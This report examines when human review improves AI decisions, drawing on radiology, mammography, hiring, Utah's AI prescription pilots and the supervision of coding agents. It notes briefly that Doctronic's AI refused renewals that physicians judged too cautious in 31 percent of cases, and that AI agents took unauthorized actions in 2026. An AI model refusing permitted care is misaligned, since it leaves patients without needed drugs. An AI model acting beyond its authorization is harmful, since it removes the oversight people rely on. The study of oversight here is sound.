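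*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the reviewer's two errors in a military experiment. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer against a guide.

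| Share of all rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By this count, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but rejected correct advice about as often. The 45 percent is almost certainly too high, however, because Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch to the correct advice, which seems to include people who already had the right answer. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis covers 1,592, so it apparently includes rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot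 separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The result on wrong advice is more reliable. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but so is much greater familiarity with AI, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the advisor had been extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public.

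Reviewers' behavior can change a great deal over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or begun to check less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, some of them must have been rejecting many real clots or accepting many false ones.

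Human review can become less effective as the AI improves. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon argues that workers put less effort into inspection when they expect to find nothing, so a firm has to pay more to motivate careful review as its AI gets better. The clinic's doctor would find an error in about one of every 50 results from the original AI but only one in 200 from the improved one. If the doctor becomes less careful as a result, review will start to do harm even sooner as the AI improves.

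### Counting the same evidence twice

People can take good advice seriously and still gain nothing from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with an AI's predictions and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. Most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers scored their answers against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

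The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, so they were using the predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

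Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

A small example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose a doctor is examining a patient, and 20 percent of similar patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. The AI then also reports a 50 percent chance.

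The doctor's conclusion should depend on what evidence the AI used to reach 50 percent. If the AI detected the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the chance is still 50 percent. If it detected a separate sign that is just as informative, the odds should rise by another factor of four, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The doctor sees the same number either way. A doctor who always assumes separate evidence multiplies the odds by four in both cases. One who assumes separate evidence but gives the AI half weight multiplies them by two, the square root of four.

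| | AI detected the same shadow | AI detected a separate sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 50% | 80% |
| Doctor assumes separate evidence, full weight | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor assumes separate evidence, half weight | 67% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, the doctor gives the AI's answer too little weight but still adjusts in the right direction, and ends up closer to the truth than without it. The doctor in the left-hand column counts the shadow twice, so seeing the AI's answer makes their estimate less accurate. If that doctor treats anyone with more than a 60 percent chance of disease, the AI has caused an unjustified treatment.

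The example also suggests why uncertain predictions do harm. When only 20 percent of patients have the disease, a prediction of 50 percent is evidence that a patient has it, even though the number sounds neutral. A doctor who has already taken the shadow into account will then overestimate the risk.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each case, given how the radiologists behaved. They found that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The AI was an image model from 2019, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to it with 50 examples, so doctors who work with a better system for months might do better.

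An AI's answer may also distract doctors from information that only they have. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that without AI, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. This pattern reversed when the AI's prediction appeared next to the history. But Agarwal and colleagues found no clear sign that the AI changed the average benefit of clinical history. Both results can be true if the loss is confined to the cases where history matters most. Those are also the cases where a hospital has the best reason to involve a doctor.

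How much a person gains from an AI therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the AI's ability and this overlap determine whether the team, the person alone or the AI alone is most accurate. It also reports that AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they missed much of the possible benefit by giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

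In the account from Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring says that an organization may therefore do better with a less accurate AI that uses different information. The clinic, for example, might gain more from a program that searches patients' drug records for causes of a strange result than from one that interprets the same blood test slightly better than the doctor does.

### Why no simple rule is safe

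Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any rule for combining two opinions, such as a radiologist's and an AI's, can do worse than the less accurate party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This holds even if neither party makes any mistakes in reasoning. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability. The rule turns those probabilities into an answer, for example by averaging them or following whichever party is more confident.

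The following example has 150 patients.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate that they are ill | AI's estimate that they are ill | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 90 percent chance of being ill, and 90 of them are. The doctor gives the other 50 a 40 percent chance, and 20 of them are ill. The same is true of the AI. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50 percent, each classifies 120 of the 150 patients correctly, or 80 percent.

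Now suppose the clinic follows whichever party is more confident. An estimate of 90 percent is further from 50 than one of 40 percent, so the clinic calls all 20 disputed patients ill and is wrong about every one. It is right about only 110 patients, or 73 percent, which is worse than the doctor or the AI alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 65 percent for each disputed patient, so it leads to the same errors. Calibration describes how often each party is right overall, but not how often each is right when the other disagrees.

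The theorem does not rule out complementarity. If the clinic kept records of these disagreements, it would find that the disputed patients are always healthy. It could then call a patient ill only when both the doctor and the AI do, and it would diagnose 130 patients correctly, or 87 percent. Programs that learn when to pass a case to a person use such records. Peng and colleagues also note that combining opinions can work when the errors are independent, which is why a majority of jurors can be more reliable than any one of them. But a clinic can't assume that a doctor and an AI reading the same test make independent errors.

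One arrangement that is safe without such records is to let one party decide and have the other step in only when completely certain of an error. For example, a doctor might overrule the AI after finding that the blood came from a different patient. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because the doctor may be right less often than that in the cases where the AI disagrees. The theorem also gives every error equal weight, so a rule that makes the clinic slightly less accurate could still be worth using if it prevents the most serious mistakes.

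### Whether reviewers can learn when to trust the AI

Reviewers could learn where they and the AI tend to go wrong if they found out the right answers afterward. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

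Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30). This fits the idea that people learn from an explanation what the AI relied on, and from feedback when that leads to mistakes. It may also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average.

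The evidence for this is still limited. The positive figure comes from 24 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it could be zero. No study in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. However, the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for several other features one at a time.

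Many workplaces give as little feedback as these experiments did. The clinic's doctor learns quickly if a repeat test contradicts a high potassium reading, but may never hear about a dangerous result that the AI filed as normal and the doctor approved. Years can pass before anyone discovers a missed cancer. To give the doctor better feedback, the clinic would have to retest a random sample of approved results and show the doctor the outcomes, including cases in which the doctor wrongly overruled the AI.

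### Loss of skill

Working with an AI might also make reviewers worse at doing the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Four centers in Poland introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

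A fall of 6 percentage points could have serious consequences for patients, but the study cannot establish that the AI caused it. It compared two short periods in one country and had no group of doctors who never used the AI. The season changed, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

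A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

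| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and theirs was the only change large enough to rule out chance. Neither group was clearly better or worse once they no longer had the AI.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some patients during a period when they were using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any loss of skill may have faded, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their trial also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

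The figures for experienced doctors are more informative. After the AI was gone, their odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher than before. The Polish study estimated a 31 percent reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The risk for beginners is that they may never develop the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, however, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI got better results in later colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

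How much a loss of skill matters depends on what the organization needs the person to do. If a colonoscopy center always has the AI running and finds more growths with it, weaker unaided skills do little harm until the system fails. But if the clinic employs a doctor to catch its AI's mistakes, it depends on the doctor's unaided skills. The Wharton professor Sonny Tambe suggests taking the AI away from time to time to keep people in practice. The clinic could have its doctor read a sample of results before seeing the AI's answers, which would also show whether the doctor's own accuracy was falling.

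## When speed and volume justify automation

If the clinic's workload grows from 400 blood test results a day to 4,000, reviewing every result takes ten doctors instead of one and costs $8,000 a day instead of $800. The AI can file the extra results at very little cost. Testing it costs no more, since the same 6,000 or so results are enough to show that it meets the clinic's accuracy requirement. The clinic would collect them in a day and a half instead of 15 working days.

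### When reviewers are scarce

A clinic often cannot hire ten doctors at any reasonable wage. Each review then takes a minute the doctor could have spent on other work, which may be worth far more than the wage for that minute. At $2 a review, checking the original AI paid off once a misfiled result cost more than $282. If that minute could prevent $10 of harm elsewhere, for example by letting the doctor see a patient with chest pain sooner, the threshold rises to about $1,400.

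Review also takes time, and the delay grows quickly as reviewers approach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, results arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour and a doctor reviews them at an average rate of μ. The average time from arrival to a finished review is 1/(μ − λ) hours. A doctor who can review 60 results an hour and receives 48 finishes each one an average of 5 minutes after it arrives. At 57 an hour the average is 20 minutes, and at 59 it is an hour. If 60 or more arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing. A manager who keeps the doctor almost constantly busy saves on wages but makes urgent potassium results wait. Sending the doctor only the doubtful tenth of those 59 results would bring the average down to about a minute.

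Patients who cannot see a doctor at all lose even more. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected shortage of up to 86,000 physicians in the United States by 2036 and an average wait of about 26 days for new patients in major cities. The second figure comes from survey data on the blog of Doctronic, which sells automated prescription renewals and so benefits from the comparison. But even if each day without treatment costs a patient only $1, a 26-day wait costs $26, or 13 times the clinic's $2 review.

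### A worse service for everyone or a better one for a few

Suppose 10,000 people need to be screened for a disease that 500 of them have. The available doctors can examine only 2,000 of them. The doctors detect 90 percent of the sick people they examine and wrongly flag 5 percent of the healthy. An AI can examine everyone, but it detects only 80 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 8 percent of the healthy. The doctors are correct for 95 percent of the people they examine, and the AI for 91 percent.

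| Service | Sick people found | Sick people missed or never examined | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors examine 2,000 people | 90 | 410 | 95 |
| AI examines all 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 760 |
| AI examines everyone and doctors examine those it flags | 360 | 140 | 38 |

The less accurate AI finds more than four times as many sick people, because the doctors never see 80 percent of them. It also causes 665 more false alarms. If finding a sick person has benefit V and a false alarm does harm C, the AI alone is better than the doctors alone when 310V is greater than 665C, that is, when V is more than about 2.1 times C. This is likely if the disease is a treatable cancer and a false alarm leads to a second scan, but not if the condition is mild and a false alarm leads to a risky operation.

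In the third service, the AI does the initial screening and the doctors review the 1,160 people it flags, which is well within their capacity. Using the AI alone is better only if finding a sick person is worth more than 18 false alarms. The last row assumes that the doctors and the AI make unrelated errors. If the doctors tend to misdiagnose the same healthy people the AI wrongly flags, they will clear fewer of the false alarms.

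### Breast screening with fewer readers

Breast screening has too few specialists for its large volume of scans, and many programs have two radiologists read each one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how these radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and how new guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to their work.

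The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide how many radiologists a scan needs. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

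| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Standard |

The first and last rows come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the middle row from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). If two readings per scan was the norm, a 44 percent reduction in readings means that about one scan in eight still got a second reader and that radiologists did some 47,000 fewer readings. False alarms did not increase. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, 1.5 percent of each group had one.

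The middle row is the latest and most important result, because a program could save work by overlooking cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. With so few cases, the true rate under AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher than without it. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes the stronger claim that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, but a difference of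 11 women could easily be chance.

The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer between screenings. Without the AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so the AI allowed those women to start treatment earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel believes the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should provide better evidence. If the AI mainly found cancers earlier, that round should find fewer of them in the AI group.

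The scans that only one radiologist reads are the weak point. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0 percent of those that appeared later. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 percent and left the second almost unchanged. With either version, more than half of the cancers that screening misses would therefore get only one reader under the MASAI rule.

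MASAI supports replacing most second readings, but it is not evidence for dropping the first, because a radiologist looked at every scan. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, suggests the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and shorten waits for patients.

### Job interviews led by AI

Companies that hire thousands of people for similar jobs face the same shortage of staff time. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI that gathers information through voice interviews with applicants, while human recruiters still decide whom to hire.

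The study took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling 48 entry-level customer service openings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applicants who got no choice, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

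Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In the 2025 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces, they were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to start and still be there after 30 days. Because these two figures are nearly equal, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay that long as other new hires. The firm therefore gained a larger number of suitable workers from the same applicants. According to the 2026 version, the new hires were also no less productive.

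Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency. A human interviewer may skip a question late in the day or follow an irrelevant tangent, and across thousands of interviews these differences add noise to the evidence recruiters use. The AI covered the topics more evenly while still responding to each applicant. Consistency also gives simple formulas an advantage over experts in combining evidence.

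Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, perhaps because they could schedule the interview more easily. A real choice by people who wanted a job is better evidence about behavior than a rating of an imaginary recruiter, but it does not show that they would accept an AI that made the hiring decision.

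Automation also shifted some work from interviewing to review. Technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI's interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes as those from human-led interviews. For illustration, if a human interview takes 20 minutes plus 5 to review, and an AI interview takes 10 minutes to review, the firm saves 15 minutes of staff time per applicant rather than the 20 spent on the interview. Any firm whose recruiters are already short of time needs to count the review as well as the interview.

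In a second field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), screening software developers with AI interviews raised the share who passed the final round by 20 percentage points. Among applicants who completed the AI interview in one part of the study, 21 percent had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A company rarely has enough staff to test every applicant's claims in person. But some of the gain may have come from applicants dropping out, because those willing to take an AI interview seem more eager to change jobs. The study did not track productivity or retention after hiring.

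### Managers who overrule a hiring test

A manager may still reject the recommendation from a test or an interview. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. After the firms adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer.

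Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often chose yellow applicants while green ones were available hired people who left sooner. If managers had made these exceptions only for applicants with strengths that the test cannot measure, the results should have been better.

The managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for other qualities in an employee, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions led to higher productivity. The managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, so those who did it most may have differed in other ways. The result is also an average, and some managers may know when to overrule, just as the large adjustments by supply-chain experts improved their companies' forecasts. A firm with many hires can find out which managers do by recording every override and comparing how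 long those employees stay. It could then let the managers with good records continue and require the others to give a reason that the test could not have taken into account.

### Firms that brought people back

A firm that automates a large volume of work can see the savings at once, but the losses may take months to appear. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said it had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the AI but wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

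Klarna's 2024 figures measured speed and volume, so they would not show when a customer got a quick but wrong answer or gave up. In terms of the cost rule, Klarna had a good estimate of its staff savings but a poor one of the cost of its errors.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course for a different reason. In July 2025 it planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI that answered calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, withdrew the cuts and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The AI may have handled its own calls well, but the bank was wrong to plan the cuts before establishing how much work would be left for staff.

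Two cases from 2025 do not show how often automation fails, and firms have little reason to publicize reversals or uneventful successes. Both companies could recover fairly easily because they could still find people who knew the work. A clinic whose doctors have not read blood tests for five years might find it harder to recover.

### Reducing review in stages

Utah is testing a gradual approach in which review decreases as evidence accumulates. In a one-year pilot ending October 5, 2027, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It uses a face scan and a questionnaire to choose from preapproved treatments, and does not treat severe acne.

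| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterward |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample of prescriptions afterward |

Accounts of physician review in the Utah pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog, describes two physicians independently reviewing each case at first. Later reviews cover a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the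 state's written approval.

The pilot also keeps someone answerable when no doctor approves the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. Federal law still applies, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

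### What 500 patients can prove

The clinic's figure of 6,000 test results came from a shortcut called the rule of three, and the same calculation shows how much a clean record in Utah would prove. If a harm occurs independently in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

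| Cases without the harm | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 patients without a serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. After 500, it could still be 0.6 percent. These are upper limits, and the real rate for an acne cream is probably much lower. But the first 500 cases wouldn't rule out a rate of 0.6 percent, which would mean 600 serious harms if the company went on to treat 100,000 people.

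Even these limits are somewhat generous. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it does harm, so a lack of harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. Only the second stage tests what happens when the AI acts alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the AI has prescribed unchecked for 400, and the limit is 0.75 percent. The first stage also measures how often physicians disagree with the AI, but an AI that just meets the 95 percent agreement target in 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10 percent.

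Rare harms will most likely go unseen. If the AI seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the first 500 will be affected. A danger to a small group can also be missed in the average. If one patient in 50 has a condition that makes some treatment risky, the first 500 patients include only about ten such people. Even if none of them is harmed, that is consistent with a risk of up to 26 percent for that group. The company says the first two stages could be over in 12 weeks, which may be too short for slow side effects to appear. The safety record of one version of the AI also may not apply to the next.

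The third stage can detect some of what the first two miss. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100. In the first month, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 percent of prescriptions, but only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one that affects 0.1 percent. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with harms that patients notice and connect to the treatment, but not with cases where another disease was mistaken for acne.

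Utah's other pilots use larger samples. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, in a pilot that renews psychiatric prescriptions, physicians must approve the first 250 requests, with more than 98 percent agreement, and review the next 1,000 afterward, with more than 99 percent agreement. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in Doctronic's pilot, which renews 191 common drugs, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting each class separately is a good way to prevent a long record on safe drugs from hiding errors on risky ones.

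Doctronic's results show that agreement between an AI and physicians is hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed 91 percent of the time. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97 percent. A second chance at approval is bound to raise the figure, but the second physician also disagreed with the first in most of the disputed cases, so a disagreement with the AI is not always the AI's error. Utah now asks companies to compare disagreement between the AI and physicians with disagreement among physicians, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

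The AI also declined to renew in 28 percent of cases, and physicians considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious. A count of serious harms would miss these overly cautious refusals, because leaving a patient without a needed drug looks like a safe outcome. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits. The state planned to measure most of the benefits only in later phases.

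Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in April 2026. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in designs like these becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Department of Commerce responded in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before each reduction in human review. Seven months after the partnership began, a physician was still approving every renewal.

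The objection is stronger when the stages are short and the possible harm is serious. If the harm is a rash that costs $1,000, a limit of 0.6 percent means an expected loss of up to $6 per patient, which is less than many people would pay to avoid a 26-day wait. If the harm could cost $1 million, the same clean record leaves an expected loss of up to $6,000 per patient, and the state would need far more than 500 cases before it let physicians stop approving each one.

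## How people approve the work of AI agents

A physician in the Utah pilot approves one prescription at a time, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a job. A person can approve each action, the plan, the work at a few fixed checkpoints, only the exceptions, or the finished work. The choice determines how often the person has to decide and how much damage the agent can do before anyone checks.

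### One software change, step by step

Suppose the clinic's software misreads the units from a new blood-testing machine, and the clinic asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent takes 60 actions, which fall into seven steps.

| Step | Can the clinic undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read the existing code and write a plan | Nothing to undo, unless the agent sends private data elsewhere |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
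| Test the edited code on made-up results | Yes, if the test can't reach live systems |
| Add the change to the code that the clinic's programmers share | Usually, unless the agent overwrites the record of earlier versions |
| Convert the units of results already in the patient database | Only from a backup |
| Publish the new version, which starts filing real results | The software, yes, but not the treatment it has already influenced |
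| Email patients whose earlier results were wrong | No |

The five kinds of approval put the clinic's programmer at different points in this job.

| Approval falls on | What the programmer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Approves all 60 actions one at a time | Each action gets little attention |
| The plan | Approves the list of steps before the agent starts | The agent may meet a problem that the plan left out |
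| Fixed checkpoints | Approves the database change, the publication and the email | A harmful action between checkpoints goes unseen |
| Exceptions | Answers when the agent is unsure or an action breaks a rule | Someone or something has to recognize the exception |
| The finished work | Reviews the result at the end | The patients already have the email |

If the programmer has ten minutes for the whole job, approving every action leaves ten seconds for each. Approving only the last three steps leaves more than three minutes for each, enough to confirm that a backup exists and to read the email.

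Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve the agent's plan because people sometimes ignore repeated requests during long tasks. Users can edit the plan before the agent begins and interrupt the agent later. Anthropic also lets users set a rule for each kind of action, for example that its AI may always read a calendar but must ask before sending an invitation. For exceptions, Cheng and Cheng propose that an organization specify when the agent asks and who answers. They would send a question about a payment to a manager with authority over that budget, and an urgent question by text message rather than email.

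The clinic can combine these methods. The programmer could approve the plan, let the agent edit and test a separate copy, and then approve each step that is hard to undo. AI agents have taken unauthorized actions in 2026, which is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval for steps with serious consequences.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Users can instead turn on fully automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions to examine how people's choices change with experience.

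| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Many users move from approving each of the agent's actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). The approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

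Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users are still supervising is plausible, but the interruption rate supports it less than it seems to. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can do more in one turn. If a newcomer's typical turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's contained 20, the newcomer would interrupt once every 100 actions and the experienced user once every 222. Users also interrupt for many reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

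Experience may not be the only difference between the groups. Anthropic published the approval figures on February 18, 2026, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some newcomers may also not have gotten around to changing the default setting.

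An agent can also bring a person in by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that is wrong but confident will carry on without asking, just as an overconfident AI will label doubtful blood tests as safe.

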